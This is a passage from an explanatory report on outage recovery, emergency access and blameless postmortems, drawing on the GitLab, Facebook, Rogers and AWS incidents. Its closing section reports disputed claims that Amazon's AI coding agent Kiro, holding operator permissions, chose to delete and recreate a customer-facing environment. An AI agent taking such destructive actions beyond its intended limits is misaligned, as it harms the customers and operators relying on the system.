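| Deleted project, current instructions | Full recovery not guaranteed | 4 to 6 days of effort |

Soft delete removes the need for most of these project restores. GitLab had built delayed deletion of projects by August 2021, and by July 2025 every user had it and could restore their own deleted projects.

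The path that led to the employee's complaint seems to have changed less. According to GitLab's help page *Deleting a user account*, deleting a user from an abuse report always removes the associated records, though this copy of the page is on another organisation's installation, which may run an older version. A waiting period would remove spam from view just as quickly, although GitLab has a reason to want a permanent option for spammers. In 2025 GitLab was still extending the waiting period to deletions by administrators.

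GitLab took longer to address recovery from larger failures. In 2024, its *Production Engineering Ops* described the company's plans for losing a zone as "unknown, undocumented, and untested". Engineers then practised recovery in exercises called game days, which raised their confidence in several components only from none to low. The table's estimate for losing a zone comes from jarv (2024), *Disaster Recovery*, a GitLab design document written before the company had simulated a full zone outage. GitLab had also never tested a complete recovery from losing a region.

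GitLab now holds game days every quarter. GitLab's *Measuring Recovery Activities* records that database exercises on staging took between 39 and 72 minutes. One ran long because the engineers reached a limit on the number of snapshots they could use. Staging results may not carry over to production, and in its *FY26* goals for disaster recovery GitLab planned to move more exercises to production. It also still planned to document who owned disaster recovery, eight years after its backups had gone untested because no one was responsible for testing them.

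### Recovery or prevention

GitLab's postmortem argues that engineers should concentrate on quick recovery instead of blocking dangerous commands. A safer version of the deletion command would have protected against this mistake, but not against disk corruption or other causes of data loss. The postmortem's ideal is an environment where people can make mistakes and easily recover from them.

Faster recovery can reduce downtime more than blocking mistaken commands. Suppose a company loses its database twice in ten years, once through a mistaken command and once through a hardware fault, and each recovery takes 18 hours. It is down for an average of 3.6 hours a year. Blocking every mistaken command would reduce that to 1.8 hours, while cutting recovery to two hours would reduce it to 0.4. If GitLab had blocked the mistaken command, it might not have learned that its backups were broken until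 some other accident destroyed the database.

Riggs argued for prevention the day after the accident, pointing out that a script for rebuilding a secondary could check that it was running on a secondary, and that this would have caught the error. He recommended his company's replication and backup tools, but the check does not require them. It takes a few lines of code, whereas GitLab's recovery programme took years. However, it works only if engineers use the script, and GitLab had not automated the rebuild. Riggs also thought the rebuild was probably unnecessary because a 4 GB delay can be normal, but he was writing before GitLab explained that the primary had deleted log files the secondary needed.

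GitLab was right to put working backups first in 2017, when it had no dependable one. That priority doesn't hold as a general rule, because some commands do harm that a backup cannot undo. For example, restoring a backup cannot recall a message that a test sent through a webhook, or make private data secret again after a mistaken setting has made it public.

Recovery is also a poor defence when it takes too long. GitLab restored its service, but the 18-hour wait had consequences for its users, and some of Atlassian's customers waited up to 14 days for data that the company could fully or largely restore. If engineers have measured a restore at nine hours and the business can tolerate only one, they need to block the command or keep a copy ready to take over.

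The argument fails if the same command can also delete the backups, because then there is nothing to recover from. Even GitLab should therefore block some commands, starting with any that delete backups or shorten how long it keeps them.

Recovery tools need preventive checks too, because staff use them rarely and under pressure. In March 2026 GitLab's engineers used the delayed replicas to recover data and had to bring three databases to the same point in time. PostgreSQL pauses a replica when it reaches the chosen time and prints a hint naming the command to run next. That command turns the replica into a primary, which can no longer apply the log. An engineer accidentally triggered this on one of the three databases, and the team had to rebuild it. GitLab's instructions now warn engineers to ignore the hint, but a script that blocked the command at that point would work even if they forgot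 the warning.

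## Keeping a way in for repairs: the Facebook outage of 2021

When a command disconnected Facebook's data centres on 4 October 2021, engineers also lost their usual ways of reaching the broken equipment. Much of the delay came from getting to it. GitLab's engineers, by contrast, could still log in to the machines they had to repair after deleting their database in 2017.

### The backbone, DNS and BGP

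Facebook's large data centres store its data and do most of its computing, while smaller facilities around the world connect the company to the public internet. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small facility and then across the backbone to a data centre. In 2021 the backbone had tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, and routers directed its traffic.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that devices need to send requests. A device asks a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. The resolver gets the answer from the site's own name servers and saves it for a time that the site's owner chooses. Facebook chose 300 seconds, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Facebook Outage of 2021*, so a resolver that lost contact with Facebook's name servers would run out of saved answers within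 five minutes.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes to internet addresses. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. If the network withdraws an announcement, other networks have no path to those addresses. This happened to addresses belonging to some of Cloudflare's customers in February 2026.

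### How a capacity check took Facebook offline

Facebook's engineers often take part of the backbone out of use to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router. During one such job, a command meant to assess capacity took down every backbone connection. Richard adds that commands issued during the maintenance changed the configuration of the backbone routers. A read-only credential would have prevented the accident if the check only had to read figures from the routers. But if Facebook measured capacity by moving traffic between links, the command needed permission to change those links.

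The audit tool should then have stopped the command but failed to because of a bug. Facebook has not said whether the tool failed to run, misread the command or wrongly approved it. These failures need different safeguards. If an audit tool can crash, the system should reject commands until the tool is working again. If the tool can misjudge a command, the system needs a separate check, such as a minimum number of backbone links that must stay up.

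*Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) describes checks of this kind on a large backbone, without naming its owner. A scheduler caps the number of operations in each group of devices and simulates whether the remaining capacity will exceed demand. The network undergoes more than a million operations a year, and people are involved in under 0.5 per cent of them. Its operators learned partly from accidents. They once lost a significant amount of traffic when maintenance took out two of three fibre paths together, and someone decommissioned live circuits by mistake. They now look for conflicts two weeks ahead and put all operations through the same system.

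The loss of the backbone set off another failure. The name servers ran in the smaller facilities, and Facebook had programmed them to withdraw their BGP announcements if they could not reach the data centres. *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021), an analysis by ThousandEyes, which sells BGP monitoring, explains why this is normally sensible. Facebook seems to have announced the same addresses from many places, so if one facility withdrew, queries would go to the next nearest. On 4 October every facility lost contact with the data centres at once, and all of them withdrew their announcements. The name servers were still running, but nobody outside could reach them.

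Several organisations recorded the outage from outside Facebook. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, quoted an analyst at Kentik, a network-monitoring company. ThousandEyes cited routing records from RIPE, a European internet registry, and Martinho and Strickx reported Cloudflare's measurements.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 15:39 | Facebook's BGP records change | Kentik |
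| About 15:40 | Routing changes from Facebook peak | Cloudflare |
| 15:42 | Facebook goes down | RIPE |
| About 15:50 | facebook.com stops working on Cloudflare's resolver | Cloudflare |
| 15:53:47 | The last route to a block containing one of the name servers disappears | RIPE |
| 15:58 | Cloudflare notices that Facebook has stopped announcing routes to its name servers | Cloudflare |
| About 21:00 | Facebook's routing activity resumes | Cloudflare |
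| 21:20 | facebook.com works again on Cloudflare's resolver | Cloudflare |

The starting times probably differ because withdrawals take time to spread and each organisation watches from different places.

DNS was the most visible fault, but the main one was the lost connection to the data centres. Some Facebook IP addresses stayed reachable, including one for facebook.com during much of the outage, but a request sent there would have reached a facility cut off from the data centres. Restoring DNS alone would therefore not have restored the service, though it might have given engineers back some of their tools.

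The outage also increased the load on other networks. Apps kept retrying and people kept reloading pages, and Martinho and Strickx reported that resolvers were handling 30 times more queries than usual. Bill Woodcock, who runs the Packet Clearing House, which supports internet infrastructure, told Krebs on Security that stray DNS traffic had risen 40 per cent worldwide. The two figures presumably count different traffic. Automated systems at several domain registration companies wrongly classified facebook.com as abandoned and listed it for sale.

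### Why the repair took hours

Facebook's engineers normally reached the data centres over the company's own network. They also had out-of-band access, a way to reach equipment without using the network being repaired. Facebook says both were down but does not explain why the out-of-band access failed. ThousandEyes concluded that Facebook did not seem to have out-of-band access, although Facebook's wording implies that it existed and did not work.

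On a mailing list for network operators, Hank Nussbacher asked whether the loss of DNS had broken the out-of-band access. Facebook has not answered this in its posts, but it would be easy to make that access depend on DNS by mistake. An engineer cannot use a separate cable if connecting requires a name that only the unreachable name servers can translate.

The loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate. An unnamed source told Krebs on Security that most employees were working remotely and could not reverse the change, while those in the buildings could not use tools tied to the company's own domains. The source's account is second-hand, but it fits Facebook's.

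Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where security slowed them further. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook chose routers and other hardware that are difficult to modify even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone.

Restarting the services was risky because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have endangered everything from electrical systems to caches. A cache keeps copies of frequently requested data so that databases do not have to answer every request. If caches normally answer 95 per cent of requests but are empty when all the users return, the databases receive 20 times their normal load. If the databases can handle only twice their normal load, engineers can admit a tenth of the users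 at first and more as the caches fill.

Facebook had practised restarting services in what it calls "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and tests how everything else copes. Meza (2018) describes weekly tests that moved work out of a data centre, partly to check that the tools for doing so still worked. Facebook credits the storms with the orderly restart, which caused no further widespread failures. But it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone. When a drill takes one region offline, engineers can still work through the others, so the drills had not taught them how to regain access without a network.

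Facebook defended its strict security, arguing that better protection every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. Outside estimates of its lost revenue start at about $60 million, or roughly $10 million an hour. If the security of its buildings and routers delayed recovery by two hours (Facebook has not given a figure), it cost about $20 million at that rate, in an event that may happen once in several years. An intruder with control of the routers could do far more damage, so the defence is reasonable for the buildings. It does not explain why remote access failed, because engineers can make an emergency connection as secure as a locked data centre without having it depend on the backbone.

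### Rumours and gaps in the record

During the outage, Sheera Frenkel of the New York Times tweeted that employees were having trouble entering Facebook's buildings because their badges no longer worked. Krebs on Security suggested that this might be prolonging the outage. In a post the next day, Facebook attributed the slow entry to deliberate security measures and did not mention badges. Both accounts could be true, since Frenkel's sources may have been talking about offices rather than data centers. According to another story, staff cut their way to the servers with a power tool. Facebook's post describes staff activating access procedures and does not support that story.

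The badge report is still worth acting on, because a lock that checks badges over the company's network can fail when the network does. A building manager can test a door by disconnecting its network cable and trying a badge.

In its written accounts, Facebook has not specified the command, the bug in the audit tool or the reason its out-of-band access failed. It also has not said when engineers entered the data centres or how long each stage of the repair took, so outsiders cannot tell whether better remote access or quicker entry would have shortened the six-hour outage more.

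### Rogers: the same problem with an outside investigation

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, home-phone and internet services across the country, affecting more than 12 million customers. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, later published an independent study, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The study relies mostly on information from Rogers, and parts of the public version are blacked out, but it describes the repair in more detail than Facebook's account of its own outage does.

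Rogers was on the sixth of seven stages of an upgrade to its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 Eastern time, staff were cleaning up the configuration of a distribution router, which passes customers' traffic to the core, and deleted a filter that limited the routes the router shared with the core. Without the filter, the router passed on full lists of internet routes, more than the core routers' memory could hold. Rogers had set no limit on how many routes a core router would accept, and within 15 minutes the whole core had stopped handling traffic.

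Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its rating algorithm took earlier successes into account, so later stages dropped to medium and the sixth to low. At that rating, staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, seek senior approval or give it extra scrutiny. The five successful stages were little guide to the danger of deleting a route filter, though they might be some evidence that the team was careful. A rating should depend mainly on what the change could break. Rogers has since adopted a new algorithm that would have rated the deletion as high risk, though Xona Partners cautions that the algorithm is complex and can be judged only in use.

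The engineers then lost the management network they used to reach and repair equipment, because Rogers ran it over the core that had failed. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company, and most staff had Rogers phones. Staff reached the operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the deletion. Nearly five hours after the deletion, Rogers sent SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites so that staff could talk to one another.

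Engineers at Rogers took about 14 hours of the 26-hour outage to find the cause. They could not see the failed routers' error logs at first, and because Rogers had made several changes that night, they did not know which to reverse. They initially concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that had overloaded them. They restored service to some customers about two hours after finding the cause, and service returned gradually until 7:00 the next morning.

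Emergency calls failed because Rogers's radio masts were still working although its core network was not. Many phones therefore stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to another network to call 911. Some newer phones did switch, and some calls got through on older parts of the Rogers network.

Facebook's name servers had the opposite problem, because they withdrew when no other site could take over. Whether an automatic system should withdraw depends on whether a working alternative exists. Rogers customers calling 911 had one, because rival networks were working.

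Rogers has since limited the routes its routers accept, built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other carriers and given its incident staff SIM cards for other networks. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) states that these measures addressed the cause of the outage and that Rogers had confirmed it carried out the study's further recommendations.

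### Mapping what each repair depends on

The procedure starts with a list of the steps needed to repair the network and what each step relies on. At Facebook, engineers had to reach the routers to restore the backbone. Many of their investigation tools needed DNS, and DNS needed the backbone. Once every part of such a loop has failed, nobody can restart it without a way in from outside. AWS found a smaller loop in 2017, when its status page turned out to depend on S3.

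| Engineers need to | At Facebook | At Rogers | Independent alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach equipment remotely | Normal and out-of-band access both failed | The management network depended on the failed core | A connection from another carrier |
| Find the cause | Many tools failed without DNS | No error logs at first | Logs and tools stored elsewhere, with a list of numerical addresses |
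| Talk to one another | Internal communication tools reportedly failed | Most staff used Rogers phones | Outside SIM cards and an outside messaging service |
| Enter buildings | Security procedures took time | First staff arrived after about two hours | Staff based nearby, and locks that work offline |

A written map goes out of date as people change the systems. In the later Meta incident, the jobs that the faulty scheduler wrongly stopped included the store that held its own records. Lopreiato and colleagues explain that a separate, more basic scheduler should have been managing that store, but the arrangement had changed without anyone noticing. The faulty scheduler therefore stopped itself, and engineers could not reverse the release in the normal way because that needed a working scheduler.

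Meta recovered with tools it had prepared for such a case. Engineers found the machines that had been running the scheduler, installed a suitable version by hand and started it with the faulty code switched off. Once the scheduler had restarted the other jobs, they reversed the release as usual. @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, dates what appears to be the same incident to March 2025 and reports that Meta contained it within minutes.

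Those tools came from BellJar, which Meta (2022) describes as a way to run infrastructure software under worst-case conditions and discover what it needs to recover. It runs a program with nearly all the company's supporting services broken. If the program cannot start, engineers have found a dependency, which may be undocumented. A smaller company can do something similar by starting each repair tool on a computer with no access to the company's network or DNS.

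### Out-of-band access and offline credentials

Out-of-band access can be cheap. An engineer on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, wrote that small networks traditionally used a back door through someone else's network. Today they could use a 4G or 5G router with an encrypted connection to a terminal server, a device wired to the control ports of the network equipment. Engineers can then configure equipment that has lost all its normal connections.

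The backup network has to be independent of the main one. Rogers sold capacity to other carriers, so a backup line from one of them might have failed in the same outage. Xona Partners suggests adding satellite links at the most important sites.

Engineers also need to prove who they are. Companies usually check logins against a central service, which a disconnected site cannot reach. An emergency credential that the equipment can check by itself avoids this, but engineers may be unable to retrieve it during an outage if it is stored in an online vault. A company can keep the credential offline, for example on hardware keys in safes at different sites.

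Requiring two key holders to act together guards against theft, but both must be reachable in an emergency. If only two people hold keys and each is reachable 80 per cent of the time, both are available in 64 per cent of emergencies. If five people hold keys and any two are enough, at least two are available in more than 99 per cent. These figures assume that people are unreachable for unrelated reasons, which would not be true if they all used the phone network that had failed.

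With automatic rollback, a router returns to its previous configuration unless the engineer confirms the new one within a set time. This can make the emergency path unnecessary, because an engineer who has cut off their own access cannot confirm the change. It does not help if the engineer confirms before the damage appears. Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on the routers involved, though Xona Partners is unsure it would have helped on the distribution routers. At Facebook, it might have restored the backbone without anyone entering a building, but that depends on details of the command that the company has not published.

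### Rehearsing the repair and the restart

Google's *Testing for Reliability* opens with the rule "If you haven't tried it, assume it's broken." Rogers held drills before its outage, but they did not reveal that the operations centre lacked a backup connection or that staff had no other way to communicate. Since then it has run tabletop drills, in which staff talk through an imaginary failure. Xona Partners recommends going further, because people in a tabletop drill can assume that a login or a phone will work.

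A company can practise for a backbone outage without switching the backbone off by removing its engineers' access. A team could work from a room without the company's network, DNS, messaging or phones, and try to log in to one router at each site. The team should time each step and have somebody travel to a data centre and get in. Engineers can practise restarting separately in the test environment, beginning with empty caches and admitting simulated users in stages. At Rogers, engineers slowed the rate at which phones could reconnect, as they had learned to do after an outage in April 2021.

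The drills should include junior staff. In a comment under the Krebs on Security article, Woodcock, writing about the industry in general rather than from inside Facebook, argued that automation lets a few senior engineers manage thousands of routers while newer engineers never learn how the routers work. Lopreiato and colleagues were similarly concerned about rarely used recovery tools, and their team now holds regular, mandatory drills with those tools.

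### When every site reports failure at once

An automatic safety reaction such as Facebook's is designed for local failures. Suppose a company has ten sites, and each independently loses contact with the data centres 1 per cent of the time. The chance of all ten losing contact at once is then 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten do lose contact together, they almost certainly share a cause, and withdrawing every route cannot send users to a better site.

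Automatic withdrawal therefore needs a minimum, like the one on server removals, so that a site withdraws its routes only if enough other sites are still announcing theirs. Sites cut off from one another cannot easily count how many still are. They could check over the public internet, or the company could choose a few sites that never withdraw automatically.

A fallback route has to lead to a working server. Cloudflare's records show that a larger block of addresses, which included the withdrawn name-server addresses, stayed announced during the outage, yet the name servers remained unreachable. Traffic for the larger block presumably reached sites with no working path to them. The sites that keep announcing routes should therefore run their own name servers, which can keep answering from their last good data.

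### Emergency access as a way in for attackers

Each emergency path needs protection because it can control the same routers as the normal one. Johnny Young, a security specialist quoted by Communications of the ACM, said that, based on Facebook's explanation of the outage, a hacker who got into the network could take it all down with a single router command. A badly protected back door would give that hacker another way in. A company that installs a mobile router at each of 100 sites also has 100 more devices to update and monitor.

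Xona Partners argues that a dedicated management network is easier to secure because customers and ordinary applications cannot normally reach it. But staff rarely use an emergency path and may not notice when somebody else does. Every login through it should alert several people by a route that does not depend on the company's network, and staff should replace the credentials after each use, including drills.

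Relaxing these security checks during an outage is risky because engineers often cannot yet tell an accident from an attack. About an hour and a quarter after the Rogers deletion, the company's chief technology officer warned his counterparts at two rival carriers of possible cyberattacks. If an intruder had caused the outage, suspending the checks to speed up the repair would have made the intruder's work easier.

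An emergency credential that can only read logs and restore the last working configuration does less harm if stolen, because a thief cannot use it to write a new configuration. Engineers facing an unfamiliar fault may need more access, so a company could keep a second credential with full rights that works only from inside a data centre.

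## Investigating afterwards: the "human error" label and blameless postmortems

Canada's regulator published an outside study of the Rogers outage, but most companies investigate their own failures and write a postmortem, which describes the incident, its causes and the changes that follow. Google expects one after any data loss or monitoring failure, and after any outage whose size or time to resolve exceeds a threshold the team set in advance. Anyone with a stake in a smaller incident can also ask for one.

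Most of these triggers depend on harm, so they can miss useful warnings. If the wrong input at Amazon had removed only a few extra servers, S3 would have kept working and the weakness in the tool would have remained. Companies should also investigate commands that nearly caused an outage.

### Writing a postmortem that leads to repairs

A postmortem starts with a timeline. Besides the commands and their results, the timeline should record what the people involved could see and what they believed at each point, because otherwise a reader who already knows the outcome will find the mistake obvious. The table does this for the last steps before GitLab's deletion in 2017, using GitLab's postmortem and the notice GitLab published during the recovery.

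| Step | What the engineers could see | What they believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the database to the emptied secondary | No output from the copying tool | The tool was stuck | The tool was waiting for the primary to send data |
| Trying again with more connections allowed | Still no output; a diagnostic program showed that the tool was waiting, but not why | Something was still blocking the tool | The same normal wait |
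| Deciding to empty the directory again | No error about leftover files, which the tool normally prints if it finds any | Earlier attempts might have left files behind anyway | The directory was not the problem |
| Running the deletion | GitLab does not say what the window displayed | The window controlled db2, the secondary | The window controlled db1, the primary |

The two servers' names differed by one digit. A postmortem that said only "an engineer deleted the wrong directory" would lead to advice to be more careful. The table suggests better fixes, such as a message from the tool while it waits, a note about the wait in the runbook, and server names that are hard to confuse.

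The writer then lists the contributing conditions and asks whether the outage would have happened, or lasted as long, without each one. At GitLab, the silent tool and the similar names helped cause the deletion, and the missing backups made recovery slow and incomplete. An investigation that looked only at the deletion would have left the backups broken.

Each repair needs an owner, a deadline and a way to tell that it works. "Improve backup monitoring" has none of these. A better entry would be "By 1 March the database team will set up an alert that fires when no backup has arrived for 26 hours, and will test it by stopping a backup." GitLab linked nearly all its planned repairs to numbered entries in a public tracker, so outsiders could follow their progress, but its postmortem gave no owners or deadlines.

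At Google, senior engineers review each draft postmortem to check whether the writers kept the important data, assessed the full impact, traced the causes deeply enough and gave the repairs the right priority. The company then shares the postmortem as widely as is useful. New engineers sometimes re-enact an old one as an exercise, with colleagues playing the original roles.

The review should cover the recovery as well as the cause. In November 2022 GitLab.com failed after losing Consul, a program that its database clusters depended on. The template for GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* includes questions about how staff worked out what to do and how they could have done it sooner. The answer was that their tools did not make it easy to restore Consul, and engineers had to do part of the work by hand.

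### What "blameless" means

The software industry's usual definition of a blameless postmortem comes from a 2012 essay by John Allspaw, who worked at the online marketplace Etsy. He later reposted it on his site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. In such a postmortem, engineers who contributed to an accident can describe in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they observed, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the sequence of events.

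Allspaw argues on practical grounds that punishing an engineer for an accident makes other engineers wary of management, so they stop volunteering details. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, faults remain hidden, and accidents become more likely. He adds that the engineer who made the mistake is still responsible for helping to design the repairs, because that person knows most about it.

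Under Google's definition, a blameless postmortem is written to identify contributing causes without accusing any person or team, and it assumes that everybody had good intentions and acted correctly on the information they had. Google also worries that fear of punishment will keep people quiet, but a company could follow its writing rule and still penalise the engineer in private, which Allspaw's version rules out.

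Neither definition requires hiding who did what. According to Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams*, a blameless review may identify the person who made a mistake, as long as nobody shames or fires them for it.

GitLab changed how it named engineers in incident reports after 2017. The engineer who deleted the database that year put their full name in the public notes. Sid Sijbrandij, the chief executive, told the magazine Increment that he advised removing it, and the engineer agreed only after arguing that publishing it was more transparent. GitLab promised to leave names out in future because other engineers might mind. The timeline in its *Post-mortem for 2018-03-12 incident* still listed engineers by user name. By 2020, the template used for GitLab's *Increased backend errors* included the instruction that a root cause can "never be a person", with suggested terms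 such as "technician" or "engineer on-call".

Job titles are more useful to an outside reader than names or the "team-member-1" of GitLab's first notice. The one engineer who knew that the copying tool could run without printing anything was away that evening, which explains why nobody recognised the behaviour. Readers don't need the engineer's name to understand this.

Allspaw's essay gave little help with running the meeting. He acknowledged this when Etsy (2016) published a guide for the people who lead its debriefings.

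### The case against "human error"

Allspaw drew on researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and industry. *Behind Human Error*, by David Woods, Sidney Dekker, Richard Cook and others, makes the central argument that an accident always has several contributors, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". Removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, and none could have caused it alone. Investigators who write "human error" have picked out one contributor, usually the last person to touch the system, and stopped looking.

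The book calls this the first story. The second story explains why the action made sense to the person at the time, and treats the error as an effect of weaknesses elsewhere in the organisation. In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, Dekker calls the belief that a system is basically safe apart from a few unreliable people the "Bad Apple Theory". A manager who holds that belief will respond with reprimands and new rules. In the chapter *What about People's Own Responsibility?*, he adds that the first story relies on counterfactuals, statements about what people should have done.

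"The engineer should have checked the server's name" is a counterfactual of this kind. It is true but does not explain why an experienced engineer failed to check. More technical wording does not help by itself. Allspaw warns in an earlier Kitchen Soap post, *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), that a term like "situational awareness" can also hide the reasons an action made sense.

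One passage, in the part of the book titled *Complex Systems Failure*, makes the stronger claim that what people afterwards call human error is "never the cause" of an accident. Taken literally, this conflicts with the book's own account of causes. If every contributor is necessary, the mistaken command is as necessary as the missing limit. The claim is more defensible as advice about what to repair. A company can add a limit to a tool once and prevent anyone from making the same slip, but it cannot stop several hundred engineers from ever typing a wrong number.

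### Accountability and repeated mistakes

Critics of blameless practice think it lets people avoid responsibility. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that software companies copied the idea from aviation and medicine, where accidents are rare and severe and official bodies change the rules afterwards. A typical software incident might be a five-minute failure, companies hold reviews every week, and teams sometimes forget the repairs. The post therefore recommends treating every incident as the fault of one person or team, or of the leader who failed to make anyone responsible. Being at fault may carry no penalty, but the post says that someone who breaks a ban on releases for personal advantage, and takes the service down for two days, should lose their job.

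Part of this is compatible with Allspaw's approach. GitLab's postmortem found that its backups went untested because nobody was responsible for them, the kind of gap his approach is meant to expose. A company can name an owner for each repair without punishing anybody for the accident.

The main disagreement is about whether engineers will still speak openly when their answers can hurt them. Stay SaaSy's answer is to punish anyone who hides information. That works for missing logs or altered records, which a manager can discover, but it works badly for what an engineer saw and believed before pressing Enter, because nobody else knows it. An engineer who half-noticed the wrong server name can leave that out at no risk, and the company loses the detail most relevant to the fix.

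Penalties also have to fall on someone who can fix the problem. Hochstein makes this point in Surfing Complexity's *My favorite developer productivity research method that nobody uses*, and says he has seen this kind of accountability break down in post-incident work. At Amazon in 2017, the engineer could have typed more carefully, but only the people responsible for the removal tool could have added a minimum capacity limit to it.

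Repeated carelessness is a better objection to blameless postmortems. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* suggests two ways to tell it from a fault in the system. Someone who ignores three separate warnings has probably used poor judgement, but if every example in the documentation includes the option that skips the warnings, the documentation is at fault. One person who keeps causing incidents may be the problem, but many people making the same mistake suggests a problem with the system.

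The second test needs care because some engineers will cause more than one outage by chance alone. Suppose a company has 50 equally careful engineers, each of whom causes an outage on average once in ten years. Over three years, there is about an 85 per cent chance that at least one of them causes two or more, and about a one in six chance that somebody causes three. Engineers who do most of the risky maintenance will also have more accidents. Before judging somebody careless, a manager should compare the number of mistakes with the number of risky commands that person ran.

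Keeping discipline out of the postmortem is sensible. The review establishes what happened and what to repair. If it turns up sabotage, deliberate rule-breaking or concealment, managers can deal with that separately, under rules that engineers knew beforehand. Engineers are then protected from discipline for honest mistakes, including embarrassing ones.

### How the S3 and GitLab reports compare

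In its report on the S3 outage, AWS said that the engineer entered one input incorrectly, and it also faulted its own tool, which "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". AWS did not use the words "human error", but the trade publication CIO Dive said the outage was due to human error and attributed this to AWS's statement.

AWS's report gives little of the second story. It omits what the engineer saw after pressing Enter, how soon anyone connected the command with the failure, and whether the playbook made the wrong input easy to type. The main repairs do not depend on these details, because a capacity floor stops an oversized removal whatever caused the mistake. A company can therefore sometimes make the right repair without knowing why the operator erred. The details matter for other tools, where a confusing playbook could cause a mistake that no floor would catch. AWS said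 it was auditing those tools but gave no date for finishing.

GitLab's report is much fuller, though its method of analysis has a gap. The company used the "5 Whys", a technique in which each answer prompts the next question. It asked why GitLab.com was down (an engineer had emptied the wrong directory), why anyone was emptying a directory (replication had stopped), why replication had stopped (heavy load), why the load was heavy (spam and the removal of an employee's account) and why the account was being removed (a troll had reported it).

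The second answer explains why the directory on the secondary had to be empty, but not why the engineer ran the command on the primary. The chain never returns to that question and ends with the handling of abuse reports, a real weakness but only distantly related to that mistake. GitLab still planned to change the shell prompt on its machines, so somebody had considered the confusion between servers, but that change did not come from the chain.

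A second chain, on the slow recovery, worked better because GitLab let it branch. Several of its eight questions start from a new point, such as why the company had not switched on disk snapshots or why nobody tested the backups regularly. The question about testing led to the finding that nobody was responsible for the backups. If every accident has several necessary contributors, one line of questions can follow only one of them, so a team should write down all the answers to each "why" before choosing which to pursue.

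Besides publishing its report, GitLab streamed the repair on YouTube, to a peak audience of about 5,000. Sijbrandij doubted that the stream sped up the work, although a PostgreSQL expert who joined the calls helped. He also told Increment that the engineer reported the mistake in the company's chat several minutes before the monitoring raised an alarm. This is the behaviour to expect if Allspaw is right, but one case isn't enough to establish that GitLab's culture was the reason.

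Companies choose which failures to describe in public. On its post-event summaries page, AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers. That is a reasonable way to limit the work, but outsiders must rely on press statements for smaller events, including ones other operators would learn from.

### Whether blameless practice reduces outages

Google says with confidence that its investment in postmortem culture means fewer outages, and writes in a later chapter that, in its experience, a blameless culture "results in more reliable systems". Neither chapter gives figures for outages before and after the change, or compares Google's teams with teams that worked differently. Google does survey its teams on whether the postmortem process helps them and whether it takes too much effort, but their answers don't measure its effect on outages.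 Allspaw's essay describes a plausible mechanism but includes no measurements.

Even a company that tried would find it hard to measure whether blameless postmortems improve reliability. Suppose engineers have 100 small incidents a year and report 40 of them because they fear trouble. The company stops punishing mistakes, the true number falls to 80, and engineers now report 72. Incidents have fallen by a fifth, but the recorded total has risen by 80 per cent. Large outages are harder to hide, but a company has too few of them in a year for a modest change to be detectable.

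Some evidence supports the repairs that postmortems produce. After Google erased its satellite machines, the limits it added made a similar fault much less damaging three years later. But a company that had fired the engineer could have added the same limits, so this does not show that the investigation had to be blameless. The case for protecting engineers rests on the idea that frightened people reveal less. That idea is probably right and is easy to act on, but protecting engineers should not be expected to reduce outages measurably on its own. In an undated talk, Allspaw himself urges companies to go beyond current postmortems and study how people perform during incidents, which he says takes real commitment.

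### Kiro and the meaning of "user error"

A recent dispute over the "human error" label concerns whether a person or an AI agent was at fault. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* presents the newspaper's account and Amazon's answers. In a public correction, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls".

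| Question | Financial Times, from its sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Engineers let it make changes, and it chose to delete an environment and create it again | Its public correction does not mention a deletion |
| How large was the outage? | 13 hours, on a system used by customers | A "brief" and "extremely limited" event affecting one service, Cost Explorer, in one region in mainland China; no customer inquiries |
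| What allowed it? | AI tools had the same permissions as the operator, and the engineers needed no second approval | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Was there a second AWS outage? | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | No |

Cost Explorer lets customers track what they spend on AWS, so an outage there inconveniences them but does not stop their services. Amazon first told the newspaper that the second event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Both statements can be true, but the first left open the possibility of an outage within AWS, and the second ruled it out.

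TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The deletion is the central claim of the newspaper's story, and it rests on unnamed sources.

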